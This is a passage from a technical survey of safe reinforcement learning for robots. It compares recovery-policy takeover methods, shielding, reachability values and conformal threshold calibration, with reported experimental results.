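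The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each recovery step by how likely the task policy was to choose that action, divided by how likely the recovery policy was to choose it. A deterministic recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, so with continuous actions it has no probability density to divide by. When Daneshmand and colleagues made the recovery policy random to test the correction on Ant, the variance of the weighted gradient was about 10¹³ times that of their own method for the first 1.2 million steps. Training with capped weights gave a reward of 793, compared with 1,325 for their method. It also led to fewer falls (2,066 compared with 4,682), which they attribute to a weaker policy rather than safer behaviour.

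#### Dropping recovery steps from the gradient

SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the task policy's parameters:

∇J = E[R × Σ mₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

J is the composite policy's expected return, R is the total discounted reward of a run, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability (or density) with which the task policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ. The mask mₜ is 1 when the task policy has control and 0 when the recovery policy does.

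The formula works because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the task policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the task policy's choices depend on the parameters being trained, so the other factors drop out of the gradient. The outcome of a recovery still affects the gradient because R covers the whole run. If the robot falls during a takeover, the lost reward lowers the credit for the task policy's earlier actions.

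Daneshmand and colleagues also tested two otherwise identical versions on Go1, one with the mask and one that treated recovery actions as the task policy's own. The robot fell 1,436 times on average with the mask and 117,340 times without it. The task policy would hardly ever have chosen the recovery actions itself, and the resulting probability ratios made the training updates explode.

The formula requires a trigger that depends only on the state, so it doesn't directly apply to Recovery RL's zone of state-action pairs. In Recovery RL, the proposed action helps cause the takeover, and the task policy needs to learn from what follows. Dropping those steps would discard that information.

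### The failure cycle on Ant

A poor recovery policy can keep the task policy from learning. On Ant, the task policy leads the robot into an unsafe state, and the recovery policy often fails to save it. The task policy learns little about avoiding such states, so the robot keeps returning to them in later episodes and failing in the same way.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with an on-policy adaptation of Recovery RL that keeps the relabelling but trains the task policy with PPO and uses SafeExplorer's distance trigger. On Ant, the adaptation fell 51,987 times on average and earned a reward of 76, while plain PPO fell 37,600 times and earned 259. The difference in falls is more than three times its standard error. On the other two robots, where the recovery policies were more reliable, the adaptation fell less often than PPO, with 1,298 falls compared with 3,899 on HalfCheetah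 and 1,753 compared with 17,458 on Go1. These results concern how the adaptation handles its data and do not test the original Recovery RL.

Halving the maximum trigger radius enlarged Ant's recovery zone, and the earlier takeovers prevented many falls, reducing the adaptation's total to 15,628. The reward was still only 103, so the robot hadn't learned to walk.

#### Imitating only successful recoveries

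SafeExplorer breaks the cycle by teaching the task policy to recover by itself. It adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

−(λ/N) × Σ wₜ log π(recovery action at step t | sₜ)

The sum covers the N recovery steps in a batch, and λ sets the strength of the imitation. The weight wₜ is 1 if the takeover ended with the robot back in the safe region and 0 if it ended in a fall. Training therefore makes the task policy more likely to choose actions from successful takeovers, while actions from takeovers that ended in a fall add nothing to the sum.

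The full method also changes how PPO values a takeover. If the robot returns to the safe region after k steps, the takeover state gets γᵏ times the value of the state it returned to. Recovery steps earn no reward during training, so longer takeovers lower the value more. With a reward discount γ of 0.99, Ant's average takeover of 159 steps leaves 20% of the later value, while HalfCheetah's average of about 5 steps leaves 95%.

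The table shows what happened as Daneshmand and colleagues added each part. The first and last rows are averages over ten runs, and the middle two are averages over five.

| Version | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah falls | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery steps kept | 4,884 | 165 | 1,364 | 4,505 | 6,004 | 2,844 |
| Recovery steps dropped | 1,982 | 306 | 222 | 50,011 | 4,374 | 972 |
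| Also with calculated takeover values | 3,870 | 73 | 174 | 35,481 | 4,473 | 926 |
| Also with imitation of successful recoveries | 3,855 | 15 | 2,698 | 866 | 5,509 | 830 |

Dropping the recovery steps did not help Ant by itself. The version that kept them did far better, but it is a poor test of the bias because a mismatch in its stored probabilities gave those steps almost no weight. The large improvement on Ant came with imitation. A separate set of ten runs supports this. With the mask and imitation but without the calculated takeover values, Ant earned 2,866 and fell 662 times.

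Ignoring failed recoveries also changes what the task policy learns. Daneshmand and colleagues tried a softer weight, based on how much the estimated value changed during the takeover, so that failed recoveries also affected the task policy. With this weight, the reward on Ant was 663 and the robot fell 11,745 times.

The success test doesn't filter out needless takeovers, because a recovery from a harmless state nearly always succeeds. If the zone is too large, the task policy may learn to copy retreats it never needed, so the imitation strength, λ, needs to be set with some care. On Ant, raising λ from 0.001 to 1 cut the reward from 2,936 to 1,010.

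### Training the critic and recovery policy first

An older design avoids some of this feedback by training in stages. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a random policy first explores the environment, and a safety critic learns from the results. A recovery policy then learns to lower the risk that the critic predicts. Task training begins only when both are ready.

If neither changes after that, successful recoveries can't shrink the safety margin, and the task policy trains in a stable environment. But the critic predicts what would happen if the agent kept acting at random. A random agent may hit an obstacle from places where a competent one would be safe, so the zone is likely to be too large, and task training doesn't correct it.

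The system encourages imitation through an extra reward:

b(s, a) = α × f(risk of s) × k(a, recovery action)

The function f rises from 0 to 1 with the risk, k measures how close the task policy's action is to the recovery policy's, and α sets the size of the bonus. If f is zero below a risk threshold and α is very large, the recovery policy's action earns the highest immediate reward in a risky state.

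The bonus reduced violations in a simulated navigation task, but it doesn't depend on whether the recovery succeeded. With a weak recovery policy, it would reward the task policy for copying actions that fail. SafeExplorer's success test is meant to prevent this. The agent also earns the bonus only in risky states, so if k is never negative, a large α could encourage it to stay there.

### Performance with recovery switched off

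A high reward during training may depend on the recovery policy. The gradient in SafeExplorer improves the composite policy's return, so the task policy can do well by this measure without learning to stay safe on its own. To check for this, Daneshmand and colleagues ran the trained task policy without the recovery policy.

| Robot | Return with recovery | Return without recovery | Late steps with recovery active |
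|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0% |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0% |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 4.8% |

HalfCheetah and Ant lost no return, while Go1 lost about 11%. Without recovery, Go1 fell in about 39% of episodes and Ant in about 12%, so an unchanged average return doesn't mean the task policy is safe.

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the difference between the two returns is at most

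2r_max × β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the reward discount, and β is the discounted share of time that the task policy would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone. On Go1, β was about 0.03 and the bound was 6,400, more than ten times the measured loss. The bound is therefore too loose to predict the loss, but it shows why a task policy that stays inside the region by itself has little to lose.

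Walker2D depended on recovery much more. The first three rows show the same recovery policy with progressively smaller zones.

| Late steps with recovery active | Reward with recovery | Reward without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 636 | 260 |
| 20% | 333 | 206 |
| 10.5% | 283 | 261 |
| Trained without a recovery policy | not applicable | 861 |

Without recovery, the largest zone's advantage disappeared, and the three task policies were about equally poor. With the largest zone, the walker had stayed up longer but hadn't learned to walk any better. A walker trained with PPO alone earned more than three times as much reward as any of them.

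On Go1, the effect of zone size depended on how the system handled recovery steps. Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method once with a substantial recovery zone and once with a trigger radius so large that takeovers almost never happened. They then tested the task policies without recovery.

| Training method | Reward after training with a substantial zone | Reward after training with almost no zone |
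|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 3,555 | 4,063 |
| On-policy adaptation of Recovery RL | 1,926 | 3,788 |
| The same, with a penalty for each recovery step | 126 | 2,928 |
| SafeExplorer | 4,821 | 5,173 |

PPO never used the zone, so its difference of about 500 points shows how much the two sets of runs varied for other reasons. SafeExplorer's difference is smaller. The adaptation of Recovery RL lost almost half its reward when takeovers were common, and the version with a penalty lost nearly all of it.

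Daneshmand and colleagues intend the recovery policy to stay in place after training, so the return with recovery is the relevant one. The return without recovery shows how much the system would lose if the recovery policy stopped working.

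## Calibrating the zone to what the recovery policy can do

Because Recovery RL's critic scores the composite policy, a threshold on its output won't reliably match the boundary of the recoverable set. A designer can instead score the recovery policy alone, or learn a value that shows how narrowly that policy would succeed. A designer can also keep the critic and set its threshold using failures that the recovery policy could still have prevented.

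### Scoring the recovery policy by itself

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli let the task policy take action a in state s only if

P(a violation ever happens, given action a now and the backup policy afterwards) < εₜ

The backup policy is the recovery policy. The probability is not discounted, so an inevitable violation counts in full no matter how far ahead it is. The boundary also doesn't depend on the task policy's skill, because the calculation uses only that policy's next action.

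Each step t has its own risk limit εₜ, and these limits must add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the whole run. If the starting states are safe enough under the backup policy and the system checks the condition correctly, the run avoids violations with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the task policy proposes. The limits have to be added because each task-policy action the system allows carries a small risk that the backup policy will later fail to prevent a violation.

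This makes the individual limits very small. With ε = 0.05 and a run of 1,000 steps, equal shares allow a risk of 0.00005 per step. A robot that has to cross one icy patch, at a risk of 0.01, would never get permission, although that risk is within the 0.05 allowed for the whole run. Goodall and Belardinelli find equal shares too cautious in most cases. They suggest a running budget from which the system subtracts only the risk of a violation at the next step.

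A system that has the environment's transition probabilities can check the condition by calculating the risk exactly, and the guarantee then holds from the first training step. If the system estimates those probabilities from experience, it must visit every state-action pair many times. It can also learn the risk directly, without a model, but then the guarantee holds only once the estimates have converged.

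Goodall and Belardinelli assume that danger always appears within some number of steps, H. For example, a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance must crash within a limited time. For the braking car, H has to be 21 steps at 10 m/s and 41 steps at 20 m/s. A horizon of 41 steps works at both speeds because the calculation allows for braking, and a car that can stop never reaches the obstacle. The horizon in Failure-Aware RL can work at only one speed because its simulation follows the task policy.

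Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, another method with formal guarantees, in four environments with known transition probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four. Its measured safety was above the required level in three and slightly below it in the fourth (95.1% instead of 96%, within the sampling error). They also combined RECREG with a learned world model in the Atari game Seaquest. This version earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and had a low violation rate, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

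### Gaussian-process shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process method uses their strict definition of recoverability, which requires the backup policy to reach the invariant set within N steps. The invariant set is a region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. To check this requirement before each action, the method predicts the recovery with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. For each step, it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability 1 − εₜ. The task policy may act only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies in the invariant set.

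The ellipsoids represent uncertainty about where the machine will be. They widen where the model has little data, which gives the zone a margin there. SEVI's uncertainty rule has a similar aim but uses uncertainty about how risky an action is.

A horizon that is too short would make RECREG's zone too small, because RECREG would miss violations beyond the horizon. It would make the Gaussian-process method's zone too large, because that method requires proof that the system will return to the invariant set in time. Suppose the braking car's invariant set contains only states where it is stopped, and the horizon N is 15 steps. After the task policy's step, the car has 14 steps to brake, enough to slow down by 7 m/s. At 10 m/s it could not stop in time, so it would always fail the check, and the recovery policy would take over even on an empty road.

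Like RECREG's guarantee, this one limits the risk at each step so that the limits add up to the permitted risk. It requires a linear backup controller and its invariant set before training starts. It also requires smooth dynamics, disturbances with known bounds, and a well-calibrated model whose prediction errors are close to normally distributed.

Calculating the ellipsoids avoids a large number of simulations. To confirm a risk below 0.00001 with 99% confidence by sampling, a system would need about 460,000 simulated recoveries per check without a single failure. (Goodall and Belardinelli give 46,000, which by their formula corresponds to a risk of 0.0001.)

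The experiments covered ten environments, with five runs in each. The table shows four of these environments, with the share of safe behaviour at the end of training in brackets. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding uses the exact dynamics, and the last method trains a single policy with a penalty for violations.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding | Penalty only |
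|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Car on a hill | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 624 (0%) |

The Gaussian-process shield reached 100% safety in all ten environments once the model had become accurate, but violations occurred early in training. On the cart, staying safe meant losing most of the reward, which suggests that the zone was too large for the task.

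In the extreme case of the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the task policy never acted and the robot earned exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright through an episode. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the linear backup controller and its small invariant set. The zone was right for that controller, since the system could prove recovery only from a narrow range of states. The only useful fix is a better recovery policy or a way to verify the existing one from more states.

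### A value that records the worst margin ahead

Even a perfectly placed boundary leaves the braking car less than 1 m to spare, because the risk is zero wherever the recovery policy still works. A reachability value keeps the missing information. Let h(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in violations, such as the distance to the obstacle. The value is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation

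V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. To describe an installed recovery policy rather than the best possible one, the maximum has to be replaced by that policy's own action.

If the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 14 m from the obstacle, full braking stops it 4 m short, so V = 4. If the recovery policy takes over whenever the proposed action would bring V below 2, it starts braking between 13 m and 12 m from the obstacle, and the car stops with at least 2 m to spare. If the brakes are 10% weaker than in training, the car needs 11.1 m to stop, so it still stops in time. However, with brakes this weak, the same threshold is only enough at speeds up to about 13 m/s.

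#### Why the value still needs a discount

The equation has unwanted solutions. If a network assigned −100 to every state, and no real margin were that low, both sides would agree everywhere and the whole world would look unsafe. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)}

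This version has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. *λ-Reachability* (2026) writes the equation with the opposite sign and interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues.

A lower γ gives too much weight to the present margin. Suppose the car is 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. Even under full braking, it would travel 2 m past the obstacle's edge, so the undiscounted value is −2. With γ = 0.8, the discounted value is about +4.9, so a zone with its threshold at zero would leave the task policy in control of this unrecoverable state. With γ = 0.99, the value is about −1.3, which has the right sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted formulations change the meaning of the value, and proposes one that keeps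 the boundary at zero in the right place.

#### Agile But Safe

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged Go1 robot to run at up to 3.1 m/s among obstacles. It was an early example of a robot that switches policies by such a value. Their value also accounts for reaching the goal, and its sign is reversed, so higher means more dangerous. They used a discount of 0.999999 and switched to the recovery policy when the value was −0.05 or above, slightly before the predicted failure boundary at zero.

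The value predicts whether the task policy will fail, not whether the recovery policy will succeed. If a car's task policy never brakes, the car will crash from any distance, so this kind of value would trigger a takeover even 200 m from the obstacle. If the task policy brakes late but usually in time, the value could stay in the safe range until the recovery policy has no room left to avoid a crash.

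He et al. partly close this gap through the recovery itself. During a takeover, the system searches for a velocity that brings the robot closer to its goal and from which the value function predicts the task policy would be safe. The recovery policy then tries to reach that velocity. The search assumes it can do so almost at once, so a robot moving too fast to turn may receive a command it can't carry out.

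In simulation, they tested three separately trained versions for 10,000 episodes each, with obstacles packed more tightly than in most of the training.

| Outcome | Task policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Collided | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| Ran out of time | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Average speed when successful | 2.39 m/s | 2.08 m/s |

Recovery prevented about three quarters of the collisions, but in nearly all of those runs the robot timed out before reaching the goal. He and colleagues attribute the timeouts to dense obstacles that trap the robot.

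Varying the threshold between −0.001 and −0.1 had little effect, with the collision rate staying between 4.3% and 5.8%. Changing the training labels had a larger effect. A collision label that jumps from −1 to 1 teaches the network little about an approaching obstacle, so He and colleagues raised the label gradually over the ten steps before each collision. Without this change, the robot collided in 14.7% of episodes. They trained the value only with static obstacles, and they warn that an object moving faster than the recovery policy can react may still hit the robot.

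#### TAIL-Safe

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) applies the worst-margin idea to robot arms that learn from demonstrations. At each step, a network combines three scores into one margin: whether the camera sees the object, whether the scene resembles the training data, and whether the gripper could get a good grasp. A critic predicts the lowest discounted margin the task policy will reach. When this prediction falls below zero, the system adjusts the proposed action in small steps that increase the prediction.

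To train the critic without breaking anything, TAIL-Safe reconstructed the workspace in a simulator and ran about 500 disturbed attempts per task, about 40% of which failed. On the real arm, the task policy alone succeeded in 20 to 25% of its attempts at two picking tasks. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task, though this is still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

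Recovery depends on the shape of the critic's value function. A critic trained only to classify state-action pairs as safe or unsafe detected danger almost as well as TAIL-Safe's own critic, but its output was nearly flat in 97% of the unsafe cases. It therefore gave the recovery little direction, and only 7% of the corrections reached an action that TAIL-Safe's critic considered safe.

TAIL-Safe also scores how well the task policy will do in the future, so its boundary has the same weakness as the one in *Agile But Safe*. It detected danger 410 milliseconds ahead on average, which is useful only if a correction takes less time. Ahmed and Begum report that the simulator had predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures, so the safe set may be too large where the gripper touches the object.

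### Setting the threshold from held-out failures

A designer who already has a critic can use conformal prediction to set its threshold from data. This statistical method turns scores from past cases into a guarantee about the next case, without assuming anything about how the scores were produced.

Suppose the task policy, acting alone, has caused violations in 50 runs that the critic never trained on. The designer can run the recovery policy from saved states to find the last step in each run at which a takeover would still have worked, then record the critic's score for the action proposed at that step. If the five lowest of these scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the designer can make the recovery policy take over at 0.22 or above. With this threshold, it would not have taken over in time in four of the 50 runs.

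Now add a new failure run from the same conditions. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and the system misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 5/51, or about 10%. In general, a threshold that misses k of N runs has a miss rate of at most

(k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50 runs, even a threshold at the lowest score can't guarantee a rate below 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes 99 runs.

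The 10% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the designer might have collected. For a bound p that holds with confidence 1 − β for the set actually collected, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use the condition

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

With four misses in 50 runs, the miss rate is below about 17% with 95% confidence. Recovery can also fail after a timely takeover. If "recoverable" means the recovery policy succeeds at least 90% of the time, the average guarantee covers about 81% of the runs that would otherwise have failed.

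#### Why the score must come from the last recoverable step

Calibrating on each run's highest score would set the threshold too high, because most critics give their highest scores just before the violation, though it would be easier because it needs no replays. Under the Navigation 1 settings, an exact critic's score is about 0.009 at the braking car's last recoverable step and 0.8 at the final step before impact. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would detect every collision in the test one step before impact, too late to prevent any of them. Calibrating on the last recoverable step would give the correct threshold of about 0.009, which is low because this critic's score rises so little while the car can still recover.

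The guarantee also does not limit needless takeovers. A critic that returned random numbers between 0 and 1 would satisfy it with a threshold of about 0.1, but the recovery policy would then act on about 90% of all steps. The designer therefore needs a second set of runs, without violations, to count how often the recovery policy interrupts harmless behaviour at the chosen threshold.

*Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies* uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot arm should retreat and try again. Its score measures how unfamiliar the camera images look, so the threshold sets how unfamiliar they must be to trigger a retreat, but it doesn't control how many failures the system catches in time. On a real arm, the detector raised the success rate from 26% to 35% for opening a drawer and from 31% to 38% for folding clothes. The method assumes that the robot can undo its mistakes.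 If it can, a late alarm only delays the task, but if an object breaks before the alarm, retreating won't repair it.

#### When runs stop being comparable

Conformal prediction requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this requirement.

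The 10% bound depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, in which the task policy acted alone. They do until the first takeover. After that, the recovery policy may hand back control in a posture or at a speed that the task policy never reached by itself, so the bound applies only to the first takeover in a run. To cover later ones, the designer has to collect failures with the switching active, and repeat the calibration if the new threshold changes where control returns.

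### The volume lost to verification

A designer can directly test the region left to the task policy instead of calibrating on failures. Lin and Bansal form a candidate safe set from all states whose learned reachability value exceeds some level. They draw random states from this set, simulate the learned safety policy from each one, and count the violations. The condition above then limits the unsafe share of the set.

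If the unsafe share of the set is too high, Lin and Bansal raise the level, which shrinks the set. This can remove many good states, because a single bad state with a high learned value forces the level above that value and excludes every good state below it. In a simulated task where three vehicles must avoid each other, a set with no observed violations had a volume of 0.56 and a guaranteed safety of 99.999%. When they accepted some violations in the sample, the volume rose by 45% to 0.81, but the guarantee fell to 99.974%, making the permitted unsafe share 26 times as large.

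Retraining the value on simulated outcomes, with much more weight on errors that made a state look too safe, could recover some of the lost volume. The table shows the volumes at a guaranteed safety of 99.99%.

| Task | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last task, the original value was so unreliable that no part of the set passed. A recovery system that relied on this certificate would never have let the task policy act.

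*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) reduces the loss by testing many levels at once and keeping the largest set that passes. If the levels were tested one by one and the best was picked, an unsafe set could pass by luck after enough attempts, and the paper's statistical test allows for this. The test also covers the recovery, because a state passes only if the fallback manoeuvre brings the robot to a safe region within a fixed time.

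In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious certified set for the whole state space and enlarge it only where needed. When a simulated racing drone leaves the certified set, the system samples states around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates the learned policy from each. If some fail, it shrinks the sampled region and tries again. If the drone lies in the region that passes, the learned policy keeps control; otherwise a slower planner takes over and steers the drone back. The drone overtook its opponent safely more often with this method than with the others they compared. They certify the enlarged region from the final batch of samples and leave a guarantee for the whole search to future work.

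These percentages apply to states drawn at random, but the recovery policy takes over near the boundary of the certified set, where unsafe states may be more common. Suppose 0.01% of the set is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in the outermost 1% of its volume. Then 1% of the states in that outer layer are unsafe, which is 100 times the share for the whole set. Screening a recovery policy by its catch rate avoids this problem because it tests the policy at the takeover boundary, although with far fewer samples.

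### Certificates for policies that keep learning

A certificate describes the policies and machine the designer tested. How quickly it becomes outdated depends on what was held fixed in its proof or statistics.

RECREG and the Gaussian-process method allow any task policy, so the task policy can keep learning. But both depend on the backup policy. Even a better backup policy needs a new certificate, because it may fail in a state that the old one handled, as happened with Ilie and colleagues' drifting car.

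A threshold set from held-out failures is more fragile. Updating the critic changes the scores, updating the recovery policy moves the last recoverable step, and a better task policy fails in different situations. Any of these changes can invalidate the 5/51 figure, even if all three networks have improved.

Changes in the machine or its surroundings affect every method in this section. If the braking car's brakes weaken, its verified boundary is too close to the obstacle. The Gaussian-process model could learn the new braking distance from fresh data, but until it does, its ellipsoids are in the wrong place. Its linear controller and invariant set also date from before training. TAIL-Safe's safe set doesn't adapt after training, and Ahmed and Begum found its predictions unreliable when they moved objects more than 5 cm or turned them more than 30 degrees from their usual positions.

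The simplest precaution is to freeze the critic and the recovery policy before calibration, and to recalibrate after every update or repair. Recalibrating gets harder as the task policy improves, because failures become rarer. Collecting the 50 failures for a new threshold takes about 100 runs if the task policy alone fails in half of them, but about 2,500 if it fails in only 2%. The recovery policy has to be switched off for all of these runs, so in practice calibrating at the lower failure rate requires a simulator that reproduces the robot's real failures.
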